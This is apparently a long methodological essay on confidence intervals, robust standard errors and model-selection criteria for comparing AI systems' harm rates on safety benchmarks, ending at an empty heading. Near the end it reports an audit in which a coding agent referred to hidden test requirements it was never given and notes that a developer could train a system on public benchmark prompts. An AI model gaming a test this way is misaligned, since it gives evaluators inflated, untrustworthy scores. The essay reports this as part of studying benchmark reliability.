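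People who adapt an unpaired formula to plan a paired test can end up with half the prompts they need. In one of Kotawala's examples, the systems score 65% and 60%, their results have a correlation of 0.3, and the test needs 1,028 prompts. A formula that includes the variance of both systems' scores gives about 1,470 for each of two independent groups, and multiplying that by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing gives about 1,030. A formula that includes the variance of only one system gives 736, which the same multiplication reduces to 515. Kotawala describes Miller's planning formula as unpaired, but it already allows for pairing.

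### The case against the standard interval in small samples

Miller considers the bootstrap worthwhile only for complicated sampling schemes or statistics, because the central limit theorem already gives the interval for simple averages. This argument depends on having many prompts.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how intervals perform on benchmarks with few questions. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and measured the coverage of each kind of interval. The standard 95% interval had 92.5% coverage with 100 questions and less with fewer. The bootstrap's coverage was also well below 95% in small samples, even with 10,000 resamples per benchmark.

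Two other methods stayed close to 95%. The Wilson interval corrects a circularity in the standard one, which uses the measured rate $p$ to calculate its own margin of error. For each possible true rate, Wilson's method calculates the standard error that this rate would produce, and keeps the rate if $p$ is within 1.96 of those standard errors. The result, with $z=1.96$, is

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

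The other successful method is Bayesian. It treats all rates as equally likely before updating on the data. After $h$ harmful answers to $n$ prompts, the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(1+h,\,1+n-h)$, and its middle 95% is the interval. The simulation gave this method an advantage by drawing the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues found that, with other distributions, some of the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but their coverage was generally no worse than that of the standard intervals.

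The Bayesian approach also gives the probability that one system is better. In the AdvBench example, the probability that A has the lower harm rate is about 99%, even without pairing.

For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues simulated systems whose results were usually positively correlated. The standard and bootstrap intervals were again too narrow in small samples, and a Bayesian model of the paired results did better. The standard paired interval had about the same coverage as the Bayesian one when the two true rates were equal, but did worse as the rates moved apart. The objection is therefore weaker when two systems are nearly equally safe, which is when an interval matters most.

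Arawjo ran similar simulations in 2026 and reached similar conclusions about single scores. On invented pass-or-fail data, the standard interval covered the true rate 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100. On small samples from real benchmark results, its coverage was 85% and 95%. The invented data included pass rates as extreme as 2% and 98%, which probably explains much of the gap. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed near 95% on both kinds of data.

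For paired pass-or-fail results, Arawjo prefers an interval by Bonett and Price to the Bayesian one because it had better worst-case coverage and is much faster to compute. The method adds one imaginary prompt on which only A fails and one on which only B fails, then calculates a paired interval much as before. In the AdvBench example, the interval is −7.7 to −2.3, almost the same as the standard paired interval.

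### Prompts that come in groups

In another experiment, Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with questions in groups of five, such as five questions about one passage of text. Each group had its own success rate, which varied around the system's overall rate. The benchmarks had 10 to 300 questions, or 2 to 60 groups.

Wilson's interval did not help here, because it also treats the questions as independent. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for grouped questions, were too small when there were few groups. Only a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each group had the right coverage at every size. Again, the researchers had generated the data from that same model, which a real benchmark would not fit as well. The problem still matters for safety tests, because a test with hundreds of prompts may contain only a couple of dozen distinct scenarios.

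### Where the two sides agree

Both sides accept the standard interval for a benchmark with thousands of independent prompts. Bowyer and colleagues would still use Wilson or Bayesian intervals there, which they consider easy to compute and no worse in large samples. They also point out that large benchmarks often consist of small sub-tests that each need their own interval. The two sides disagree about benchmarks with a few hundred prompts or fewer. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name an exact cutoff because it depends on the data. Miller's illustrations include a standard error for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

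For a score well away from 0% and 100%, the choice of interval makes little difference even at that size. If a system solves 137 of the 164 problems, the standard interval runs from 77.9% to 89.2% and Wilson's from 77.1% to 88.4%. Few decisions would depend on a shift of less than one percentage point. The choice matters more near 0% or 100%, where safety benchmark scores often fall.

### Rare harms

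If a system gives no harmful answers to 300 prompts, the standard error is zero and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the system never causes harm. A robust standard error is also zero, and the bootstrap gives the same interval because resampling 300 zeros produces only zeros.

A better limit comes from asking how high the true rate could be without making this result surprising. If the rate is $p$, the chance of no harmful answers in 300 independent tries is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that to 5% gives

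$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1.0\%$$

If a system gives no harmful answers on 300 prompts, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on its harm rate is about 1%. The upper end of Wilson's two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, at about 1.3%. A harm rate of 1% would mean 10,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests, so a clean result on 300 prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. With no harmful answers on $n$ prompts, the one-sided limit is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

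The standard interval can also do badly when some harmful answers do turn up. If the true harm rate is 1%, the binomial distribution gives the following coverage for intervals with a nominal rate of 95%:

| Prompts | Standard interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 92% |
| 300 | 80% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 96% |

Bowyer and colleagues' 92.5% at 100 questions is an average over rates from 0 to 1, and the results are much worse near the ends of that range. When harms are rare, the number of harmful answers matters more than the number of prompts. At a 1% harm rate, a test with 300 prompts is likely to produce only about three harmful answers.

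The standard paired interval for a difference also shrinks to a single point at zero if neither system gives a harmful answer to any of the 300 prompts, while Bonett and Price's interval runs from −0.9 to 0.9 percentage points. If A gives no harmful answers and B gives three, their interval runs from −2.4 to 0.5, so the test doesn't establish which system is safer. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 2% requires roughly 2,300 prompts if the systems fail independently, and still requires nearly 800 if B fails on every prompt that A fails on.

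### Newer tools and extensions

Several free software packages now do these calculations. Bowyer and colleagues' bayes_evals computes their Bayesian intervals, and Kotawala's llm-power calculates how many prompts a paired comparison needs. Arawjo's evalstats selects an interval to suit the type of data and the sample size, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Papers still use different methods. *MRI-Eval* (2026), which tests what AI systems know about MRI scanners, uses Wilson intervals throughout and compares two systems with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which their results differ. The AdvBench example has 50 such prompts, split 12 to 38. If each were equally likely to go against either system, a split at least that uneven would happen about three times in 10,000. *MRI-Eval* calculates this kind of probability exactly when the systems differ on fewer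 than 25 prompts and approximates it otherwise. *C2-Faith* (2026), which tests how well AI judges spot flawed reasoning, uses bootstrap intervals and describes them as well suited to simple proportions. The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues and by Arawjo contradict that for small samples.

All the intervals so far assume that the analyst fixed the number of prompts in advance. If the analyst instead checks the result at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, the chance of finding a difference where none exists rises from 5% to about 14%. *CELEUS* (2026) deals with repeated checking by using e-processes, measures of evidence designed to stay valid whenever the analyst stops. In its experiments, testing continued until the interval was narrow enough, and the final interval missed the true value less than 5% of the time on every dataset. Those results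 apply only to that stopping rule. Methods of this kind can also make real differences harder to detect. When Kotawala applied one to a leaderboard, it roughly doubled the threshold for calling two systems different.

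## What quasi-maximum likelihood theory says about the standard interval

The proposal to replace the standard interval draws on a theory about fitting statistical models that are wrong. Peter Huber set out general conditions for it in 1967, and White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, developed it into a single framework. The robust standard error from this work is useful for many fitted models, but for a difference between two average scores it is the same standard error that Miller already recommends.

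### What a wrong model estimates

Classical likelihood theory assumes that some setting of a model's parameters gives the distribution that produced the data. White asked whether, without that assumption, the estimate still approaches a limit as the data grow, and whether that limit means anything.

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the probability (or density) that the model gives to a result $x$ when its parameter is $\theta$. Averaging its logarithm over the true distribution $P$ gives the expected log likelihood:

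$$\lambda(\theta)=\text{E}_P[\log f(x;\theta)]$$

In a large sample, the average log likelihood is close to $\lambda(\theta)$, so the value that maximizes it is close to the value $\theta^*$ that maximizes $\lambda$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model is $\text{E}_P[\log P(x)]-\lambda(\theta)$. Its first term does not involve $\theta$, so $\theta^*$ minimizes the divergence and is therefore the best-fitting parameter.

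So the estimate has a limit, but White warns that it may not be the quantity the analyst wants. Suppose an analyst codes system A's 520 AdvBench verdicts as 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, then fits a normal curve and a Laplace curve, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Neither suits binary data. The best-fitting centre of the normal curve is the mean, which is the harm rate of 10%. The best-fitting centre of the Laplace curve is the median, which is 0 because most of A's answers are safe. Adding prompts would not bring the Laplace estimate any closer to the harm rate.

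Some kinds of misspecification are worse because they can keep estimates from converging even to the best approximation, as Shalizi explains in a review of White's later book on the subject.

### How much the estimate varies

The robust standard error comes from a short calculation, which Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, sets out in full. It starts from the slope of the log likelihood for one observation. Statisticians call this slope the score, but it has nothing to do with a benchmark score, so "likelihood score" is clearer here:

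$$u_i(\theta)=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log f(x_i;\theta)$$

At the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, the likelihood scores add up to zero. At $\theta^*$ their expected value is zero, because $\lambda$ is flat at its peak. A Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation near $\theta^*$) connects the two:

$$0=\frac1n\sum_i u_i(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\sum_i u_i(\theta^*)+(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\,\frac1n\sum_i u_i'(\theta^*)$$

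Two quantities determine how far $\hat\theta$ is likely to be from $\theta^*$. They are in bold to distinguish them from systems A and B:

$$\mathbf{A}=-\text{E}_P[u'(\theta^*)],\qquad \mathbf{B}=\text{E}_P[u(\theta^*)^2]$$

$\mathbf{A}$ is the curvature of the expected log likelihood at its peak. A sharp peak means a small change in $\theta$ makes the fit noticeably worse. $\mathbf{B}$ is the variance of the likelihood scores, which is large when individual observations pull the estimate strongly in different directions.

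In a large sample, the average of the derivatives $u_i'$ is close to $-\mathbf{A}$, so rearranging the expansion gives

$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx\mathbf{A}^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_i u_i(\theta^*)$$

The average on the right has variance $\mathbf{B}/n$ if the observations are independent, and by the central limit theorem it is roughly normal. The variance of the estimate is therefore

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\mathbf{A}^{-1}\,\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{A}^{-1}}{n}$$

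For a model with several parameters, the formula has the same form, but $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ are matrices. It is called the sandwich formula because $\mathbf{B}$ sits between two copies of $\mathbf{A}^{-1}$. To get the robust standard error, the analyst replaces both expectations with averages over the data and takes the square root.

The usual formula for a maximum likelihood estimate has the simpler variance $\mathbf{A}^{-1}/n$, which is correct if $\mathbf{A}=\mathbf{B}$. A correct model guarantees this. Its probabilities add up to 1 whatever the value of $\theta$, so differentiating $\int f(x;\theta)\,dx=1$ gives $\int u\,f\,dx=0$. Differentiating again gives

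$$\int u'\,f\,dx+\int u^2 f\,dx=0$$

When the data come from $f$, the first integral is $-\mathbf{A}$ and the second is $\mathbf{B}$, so $-\mathbf{A} = \mathbf{B}$. When the data come from another distribution, the integrals still average over $f$, so $-\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ can differ. White used this difference to build tests for misspecification.

### An example with the wrong variance

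Suppose an analyst has 100 measurements with a true variance of 4 and fits a normal model whose variance is fixed at 1. Apart from a constant, the log likelihood of one measurement is $-(x-\mu)^2/2$. The likelihood score is $x-\mu$ and its derivative is −1, so $\mathbf{A}=1$. $\mathbf{B}$ is the average of $(x-\mu)^2$, which is the true variance, 4.

The best-fitting $\mu$ is the true mean, so the model estimates the right quantity despite its wrong variance. Its own standard error is $\sqrt{1/100}=0.1$, while the robust one is $\sqrt{4/100}=0.2$. An interval of 1.96 model-based standard errors on either side would contain the true mean only about 67% of the time. White also showed that standard likelihood tests are invalid for misspecified models. In this example, a likelihood ratio test that should give false alarms 5% of the time would give them 33% of the time. (The ratio of $\mathbf{B}$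 to $\mathbf{A}$, here 4, is also the penalty in the Takeuchi criterion.)

The correction can also shrink the standard error. If the true variance were 0.25, the robust standard error would be 0.05, half the model-based one.

A simpler solution for this example is to estimate the variance from the measurements instead of fixing it at 1. The sample variance will be about 4, so the textbook standard error of the mean will be about $\sqrt{4/100} = 0.2$, which is correct.

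### The usual standard error of a mean is already robust

The same thing happens with other models. In many common models with one parameter $\mu$ for the mean, the maximum likelihood estimate is the sample average and the likelihood score has the form

$$u=k(\mu)\,(x-\mu)$$

where $k$ depends on the model. For a normal model with variance $\sigma^2$ it is $1/\sigma^2$, and for the biased coin it is $1/(p(1-p))$. The derivative of $u$ is $k'(\mu)(x-\mu)-k(\mu)$. At the true mean, the first part averages to zero, so $\mathbf{A}=k$ and $\mathbf{B}=k^2\,\text{Var}(x)$. Then

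$$\frac{\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{A}^{-1}}{n}=\frac{1}{k}\cdot k^2\,\text{Var}(x)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac1n=\frac{\text{Var}(x)}{n}$$

The factor $k$, the only part that depended on the model, has cancelled, leaving the ordinary variance of a sample mean. Miller derives the same formula in the appendix from a regression whose only explanatory variable is a column of ones.

To estimate the variance of the scores, the robust formula divides the sum of squared deviations by $n$, while the usual one divides it by $n-1$. For 520 prompts, this changes the standard error by about a tenth of one percent, and a common small-sample correction in statistical software removes the difference. As the number of resamples grows, the bootstrap variance of a mean approaches the sum of squared deviations divided by $n^2$, which is the uncorrected robust formula. *Models as Approximations II* (2016)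 proves more generally that sandwich standard errors are a limiting case of the bootstrap.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the model-based error is also the same. Every distribution over two outcomes is a biased coin, so the coin model can't be misspecified for a single verdict, and $\mathbf{A}$ always equals $\mathbf{B}$. It can be misspecified when a grader also gives half marks, as in the earlier example where 10% of answers scored 1, 20% scored 0.5 and the rest scored 0. There the coin model has $\mathbf{A}=6.25$ and $\mathbf{B}\approx4.30$, so the model-based variance per prompt is 0.16, while the robust variance is 0.11, the same as the ordinary sample variance.

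### The score difference

A comparison of two systems on the same prompts has one paired difference $d_i$ per prompt, and the score difference is their mean. The proof therefore applies with $d_i$ in place of $x$. In the AdvBench example, $d_i$ is 1 for the 12 prompts on which only system A failed, −1 for the 38 on which only B failed, and 0 for the other 470. The squared deviations from the mean of −0.05 add up to 48.7, so the robust standard error is

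$$\frac{\sqrt{48.7}}{520}\approx1.34\text{ percentage points}$$

The paired standard error was also 1.34.

None of this assumes that either AI system imitates correct behaviour well. The function $f$ describes the verdicts, and the calculation does not use the probabilities that the two systems assign to text. If a system were a poor model of an ideal assistant, its harm rate would be higher, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. The fact that both systems are wrong models is therefore no reason to distrust the interval for their score difference.

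The robust formula also requires enough independent prompts, so switching to it would not help with a small benchmark or very rare harms.

### Results that come in groups

Independence often fails, and the theory has an answer for that. When results come in groups, the analyst adds up the likelihood scores within each group and treats the totals as the independent terms. King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, describe this for any likelihood model. For an average score, the factor $k$ cancels as before, leaving the clustered standard error that Miller recommends:

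$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Here $c$ runs over the groups and $n$ is the total number of results.

In the example, system A answers each of 520 prompts ten times and always gets the same verdict on the same prompt. Its unsafe rate is 0.1, so the deviations from that rate total 10 × 0.9 = 9 for each of the 52 prompts that draw unsafe answers and 10 × (−0.1) = −1 for each of the other 468. The squares of these totals add up to 52 × 81 + 468 = 4,680. The square root of that sum, divided by the 5,200 answers, is 1.3 percentage points, which is the correct standard error for a universe of prompts.

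A robust standard error that ignored the grouping would be 0.4 points, the same as the coin model's, because both treat the ten answers to a prompt as independent. Someone who only switches on a "robust" option in their software may therefore get the same uncorrected standard error.

The size of the correction varies a lot across real benchmarks. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on two reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions in 588 groups, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions in 1,045 groups, it raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51.

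Pairing is also a form of clustering. Suppose all 1,040 AdvBench verdicts go into one regression with an indicator for system A. The coefficient on the indicator is the score difference of −5 points, and its model-based standard error is 2.05 points, like the unpaired one. Clustering the verdicts by prompt puts one verdict on A and one on B in each group. The two verdicts enter the coefficient with opposite signs, so the total for prompt $i$ is proportional to $d_i-\bar d$. In this case the robust, clustered standard error is smaller, at 1.34 points. An analyst who uses paired differences has already accounted for the dependence between the two verdicts on each prompt.

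### The argument over robust standard errors

Statisticians and social scientists have long argued about whether robust standard errors are worth having. In *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*, Freedman (2006) objected that they add little when the model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich estimator may give a valid variance, but the parameter being estimated is probably meaningless, "except perhaps as descriptive statistics". Freedman added that the method ignores bias, which can be large.

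The Laplace curve illustrates Freedman's concern. Its best-fitting centre for system A's verdicts is 0, and even a valid interval around 0 would give the reader no information about the harm rate.

King and Roberts made a related complaint about political science, where 66% of the regression articles in one leading journal between 2009 and 2012 reported robust standard errors. They consider a gap between the robust and the model-based standard error one of the "bright red flags" for a wrong model. A researcher who finds such a gap knows that part of the model is wrong and has little reason to trust the parts that nobody has checked. King and Roberts recommend improving the model until the two errors agree, which makes the choice between them irrelevant.

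They also point out that a robust standard error helps with only some of the quantities people want from a model. In one of their examples, the outcome is the Democratic share of the vote. A regression with the wrong variance can still estimate how that share changes with an explanatory variable, and a robust standard error can measure the uncertainty in that estimate. But the probability that the Democrat wins depends on the whole distribution of outcomes, which the model misspecifies.

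Similarly, in the benchmark example with ten answers per prompt, clustering corrects the standard error of the harm rate, but the coin model still poorly predicts how many prompts will draw ten unsafe answers. A developer who wants to know how many prompts reliably produce harm would do better to count them directly than to use the coin model.

### The objections applied to a harm rate

To test King and Roberts's advice on a harm rate, suppose an analyst fits a normal curve to system A's 520 verdicts and estimates its mean and variance. For the mean, the robust and model-based standard errors are both 1.3 points. For the variance, the robust standard error is about 1.9 times the model-based one. This gap is a red flag, and it correctly signals a bad model, because a normal curve is a very poor description of zeros and ones. The analyst follows the advice and switches to the coin model, for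 which the two kinds of standard error agree. The estimated harm rate is still 10%, and its standard error is still 1.3 points.

King and Roberts allow for this in a footnote. They say their comparison doesn't apply to inference without a model, such as using a sample mean to estimate a population mean without any assumption about the distribution. In such cases, they write, there is no model-based standard error to compare, and the correct variance is the same as the robust one.

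Freedman's exception for descriptive statistics also covers the harm rate, which is the statistic most readers of a safety benchmark want. The warning about bias still applies, because no standard error corrects for a grader that treats the two systems differently.

The objection has more force when the target quantity comes from a fitted model, as it does for leaderboard ratings.

### The defence of the best-fitting parameter

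Aronow (2016) replied in *A Note on "How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems"* that King and Roberts had confused getting part of a model wrong with leaving it unspecified. Someone who estimates a difference between two group means need not assume that the groups have the same variance, so unequal variances don't make that person's model wrong.

Aronow's example has one group of 200 observations with a variance of 8 and another of 800 with a variance of 2. The true standard error of the difference in means is 0.206, and the robust estimate averages 0.206 over 25,000 simulations. The classical regression formula, which assumes the same variance in both groups, averages 0.141. Under King and Roberts's rule, this gap would be evidence of a wrong model, even though every assumption the researcher made is true.

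The same problem could arise when two AI systems answer different numbers of prompts. The unpaired formula avoids it by estimating each system's variance separately, so it too is already robust. Aronow accepts that a more restrictive model may do better in small samples even if its assumptions are false, and doesn't claim that robust errors are always preferable.

Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) offer a broader defence in *Models as Approximations I*. They define a regression slope as the slope of the straight line that best approximates the outcome in the whole population. That line exists even if the true relationship is not straight, so a standard error for its slope refers to a definite quantity.

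Data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts show how much the choice of standard error can matter. For the share of industrial buildings, the standard error rose from 0.321 under the usual formula to 0.592 under the robust one. The estimated slope went from 2.8 standard errors above zero to 1.5, which is no longer convincing evidence of a relationship. For median income, the standard error fell from 0.187 to 0.108. The bootstrap gave 0.577 and 0.114, both close to the robust figures.

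The weakness of this defence is that the best straight line depends on where the data are. One of King and Roberts's simulations fits a straight line to an outcome that depends on $-X+\beta X^2$, where $X$ averages 3. If $\beta$ is 1, the fitted slope for $X$ converges to 5, although the true slope is −1 at $X=0$ and 9 at $X=5$. If $X$ averaged 1, the best-fitting slope would be 1. King and Roberts think the researcher should put the omitted term back, whereas Buja and colleagues regard the fitted slope as a legitimate summary of the relationship in that particular population, although they admit that such slopes are difficult to interpret. For someone who wants to know the effect of changing $X$ in a different population, King and Roberts seem to have the stronger argument.

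A mean score difference doesn't need the defence, because it can be defined without an approximating model, as the average difference over the universe of prompts. But it depends on the population in the same way. In the Chinese test by Yang and colleagues, the system that was safer on plain prompts was more harmful on disguised ones. A statistical model with one constant gap between the two systems would therefore be misspecified, but the average gap is still well defined for any given mix of prompts. Both the robust and the ordinary standard error would be valid for whichever mix the analyst sampled.

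### Modelling the groups directly

Gelman (2017), in *A debate about robust standard errors*, considers the dispute beside the point. When data come in groups or have unequal variances, he would rather model those features than fit a simpler model and widen its interval afterwards. One reason is that the simplest robust methods leave the estimate unchanged, so they don't use the information in the groups to improve it.

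Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions support this view for benchmarks with few groups, although the simulated data came from the statistical model that did best.

Modelling the groups can also change what the analyst estimates. Suppose 91 of a benchmark's 100 prompts are variants of one scenario, and each of the other nine is a separate scenario. A plain average gives the first scenario 91% of the weight. A model that estimates the harm rate for an average scenario gives it much less, closer to 10% if harm rates differ greatly between scenarios. If system A does badly only on the first scenario, the plain average could make A look far more dangerous than the model would. The analyst has to decide which rate matters before choosing a standard error.

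## What the Takeuchi criterion corrects, and when a benchmark needs it

A robust standard error describes the uncertainty in a fitted parameter. The Takeuchi criterion corrects for optimism, which arises because a statistical model nearly always fits the data used to estimate its parameters better than it will fit new data. A harm rate measured on prompts that an AI system never trained on has no such optimism to correct. Leaked prompts and publishing only the best of several variants do make benchmark scores too good, but these problems need other remedies.

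### Why a fitted model looks too good

In the earlier example, 100 measurements have a true variance of 4, and the normal model's variance is fixed at 1. Apart from a constant, the model's log likelihood is minus half the sum of squared distances from the fitted mean. The fitted mean is the sample mean, which minimizes this sum for those 100 measurements, so the sum averages only 396 and the log likelihood averages −198. For 100 new measurements, the squared distances from the same fitted mean total 404 on average, so the log likelihood averages −202. The log likelihood on the original data therefore overstates the model's fit to new data by an average of 4 units.

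The general calculation uses the notation of the previous section. Let $L(\theta)$ be the total log likelihood of the $n$ observations in hand, and let $n\lambda(\theta)$ be its expected value on $n$ new ones. The optimism of the fitted model splits into three parts:

$$L(\hat\theta)-n\lambda(\hat\theta)=\big[L(\hat\theta)-L(\theta^*)\big]+\big[L(\theta^*)-n\lambda(\theta^*)\big]+\big[n\lambda(\theta^*)-n\lambda(\hat\theta)\big]$$

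The middle bracket averages exactly zero, because the best-fitting parameter $\theta^*$ does not depend on which observations the analyst happened to draw. The left bracket is the amount by which $\hat\theta$ beats $\theta^*$ on the data in hand, and the right one is the amount by which it does worse on new data. Near their peaks, $L$ and $n\lambda$ are both roughly parabolas with curvature $n\mathbf{A}$. With one parameter, each of these two brackets is therefore about

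$$\frac n2\,\mathbf{A}\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^2$$

The average of $(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^2$ is the sandwich variance $\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}^{-1}/n$, so each bracket averages half of $\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{B}$ and the total optimism is $\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{B}$. With several parameters it is the trace of that matrix, meaning the sum of its diagonal entries. The Takeuchi criterion subtracts an estimate of it:

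$$\text{TIC}=L(\hat\theta)-\text{tr}(\hat{\mathbf{A}}^{-1}\hat{\mathbf{B}})$$

When the model is correct, $\mathbf{A}=\mathbf{B}$ and the trace is the number of parameters. Subtracting that number gives Akaike's criterion, which dates from 1973, three years before Takeuchi's, and is much better known. In the example, Akaike's correction is 1 and Takeuchi's is 4, which is the actual gap. A higher value is better on this scale, but many authors multiply the criterion by −2, so that lower is better and the penalty is twice the trace.

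Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection* that textbook versions of this derivation skip a step. The terms left out of the parabola approximation become small with high probability as the data grow, but that doesn't guarantee their average becomes small. Li and colleagues add conditions that do guarantee it, and show that the result then also holds for weakly dependent data, such as many time series.

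Rare harms show why such conditions matter. If a system gives no harmful answers to 300 prompts, the coin model's fitted harm rate is 0, and a single harmful answer among new prompts would have a log likelihood of minus infinity. As long as the true rate is above zero, a sample of any size can contain no harmful answers, so the expected log likelihood on new prompts is minus infinity. No finite penalty can correct for that, so the analyst has to keep the fitted rate above zero, for instance with the Bayesian method described earlier.

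### How large the correction is

Suppose now that the normal model has a free mean $\mu$ and a free variance $v$. Both matrices depend on $v$, and $\mathbf{B}$ also depends on the kurtosis $\kappa$ of the data, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a normal curve and higher when extreme values are more common. The diagonal entries of $\mathbf{A}$ are $1/v$ and $1/(2v^2)$, those of $\mathbf{B}$ are $1/v$ and $(\kappa-1)/(4v^2)$, and the off-diagonal entries do not affect the result. Therefore

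$$\text{tr}(\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{B})=1+\frac{\kappa-1}{2}$$

The correction is 2 for normal data, the same as Akaike's, and 5 for data with a kurtosis of 9. System A's 520 AdvBench verdicts, 52 ones and 468 zeros, have a kurtosis of about 8.1, so an analyst who fitted a normal curve to them anyway should subtract about 4.6.

Takeuchi's correction is sensitive to outliers because the analyst must estimate $\kappa$ from fourth powers. In a sample of 100 otherwise normal values, one observation six standard deviations from the mean raises the estimated correction from 2 to nearly 5. Akaike's correction has no sampling error because it is the number of parameters, so it may well be more accurate when the model is only slightly wrong.

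A benchmark analyst could use either criterion to choose between statistical models of the verdicts. In the AdvBench example, one model might give systems A and B the same harm rate (12.5%) and another might give them separate rates (10% and 15%). The separate-rate model's log likelihood is 2.99 higher, but Akaike's criterion reduces this advantage to 1.99 because the model has one more parameter. Takeuchi's correction, with the prompt as the unit, is 2 for separate rates and 1.56 for the shared rate, which leaves an advantage of 2.55. The shared-rate correction is more than Akaike's 1 because both systems tend to fail on the same prompts, so their 1,040 verdicts contain less information about a shared rate than 1,040 independent verdicts would.

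Separate rates therefore score better on both criteria. Neither criterion gives a range for the difference between the rates, which the paired interval puts at 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points. The 2.55 is an estimate from 520 prompts and would change with another sample. Estimating how much it would change requires a separate calculation.

### An AI system that never saw the prompts

The harm rate doesn't need the correction. If training is finished before an analyst draws the test prompts, the system's parameters are already fixed and play the role of $\theta^*$ in the middle bracket, whose average is exactly zero. The same reasoning applies to any score that a grader assigns to one answer at a time. Averaged over repeated samples of prompts, the sample's mean score equals the mean over the question universe. The coin model's log likelihood is still too high by about one unit after it is fitted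 to the verdicts, but the fitted rate, here 10%, is not too high or too low on average.

This is true however many parameters the AI system has. If someone applied Akaike's correction to the AI systems themselves, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, the penalties would differ by 62 billion. The total log likelihood of 520 answers of 500 tokens each, at roughly one unit per token, is only about −260,000, so the smaller system would always score better, whatever the two systems had written.

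In *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization and generalization*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020) describe the Takeuchi criterion as treating the data as fixed and the classifier as random. It estimates how a classifier trained on slightly different data would have done. In a benchmark comparison, the two systems are fixed and the prompts are random, so the standard interval describes the variation that matters.

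The criterion estimates performance on new data when there are none to test on. In large samples it is equivalent to leave-one-out cross-validation, in which an analyst refits the model once for each observation and predicts that observation from the others. A benchmark with unseen prompts already measures performance on new data directly.

### When the prompts have leaked

That argument fails if the developer trained the system on the benchmark. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes some leakage as nearly inevitable because developers now collect so much of the available text for training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists direct copies of the test files as one route, along with blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, fine-tuning sets that include similar ones, and deliberate training on test items.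 Paraphrases and translations also count, so a search for exact matches can miss a leak.

Training on benchmark questions can raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The average score was 42.5% for the first and 53.3% for the second. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics test (AIME25) and zero on another (AMC23). These benchmarks test reasoning, but a developer could just as easily train a system to refuse the 520 AdvBench requests, since the list is public.

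Leakage brings back the optimism that the Takeuchi criterion was designed to correct, but the formula is still hard to use. In a well-behaved model fitted once to $N$ examples, each example's log likelihood is too high by $\text{tr}(\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{B})/N$ on average. To apply this, an analyst would need to know which prompts leaked, how many times the system saw each one, and the matrices $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ for the whole AI system. The result would correct a log likelihood, which doesn't convert into a number of harmful answers.

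*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) proposes a simpler remedy, which is to recompute the score with every leaked example marked wrong. In the audits it reports, 23% of one coding agent's attempts mentioned hidden test requirements that nobody had given it, while its predecessor never did this. Some base models (systems that have not been fine-tuned) wrote out complete test questions and answers that were not in their input.

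For a harm rate, this means counting every leaked prompt as a failure. Suppose 100 of the 520 AdvBench prompts had leaked to system A, and all 52 of its unsafe answers were to the other 420. Its rate would rise from 10% to 29%. This is a worst case, since A would surely have handled some of the leaked prompts safely without the leak. Dropping the leaked prompts gives 12.4%, which is probably the better estimate if they were otherwise like the rest. A fair comparison would also drop the same 100 prompts from B's results.

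A developer can also train on material that only resembles the test. The same paper calls this "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from leaking. The system would improve just as much on fresh prompts of the same kind, so its score is not too high for that question universe. But the score may still poorly predict how the system behaves elsewhere.

### Attempts to compute it for neural networks

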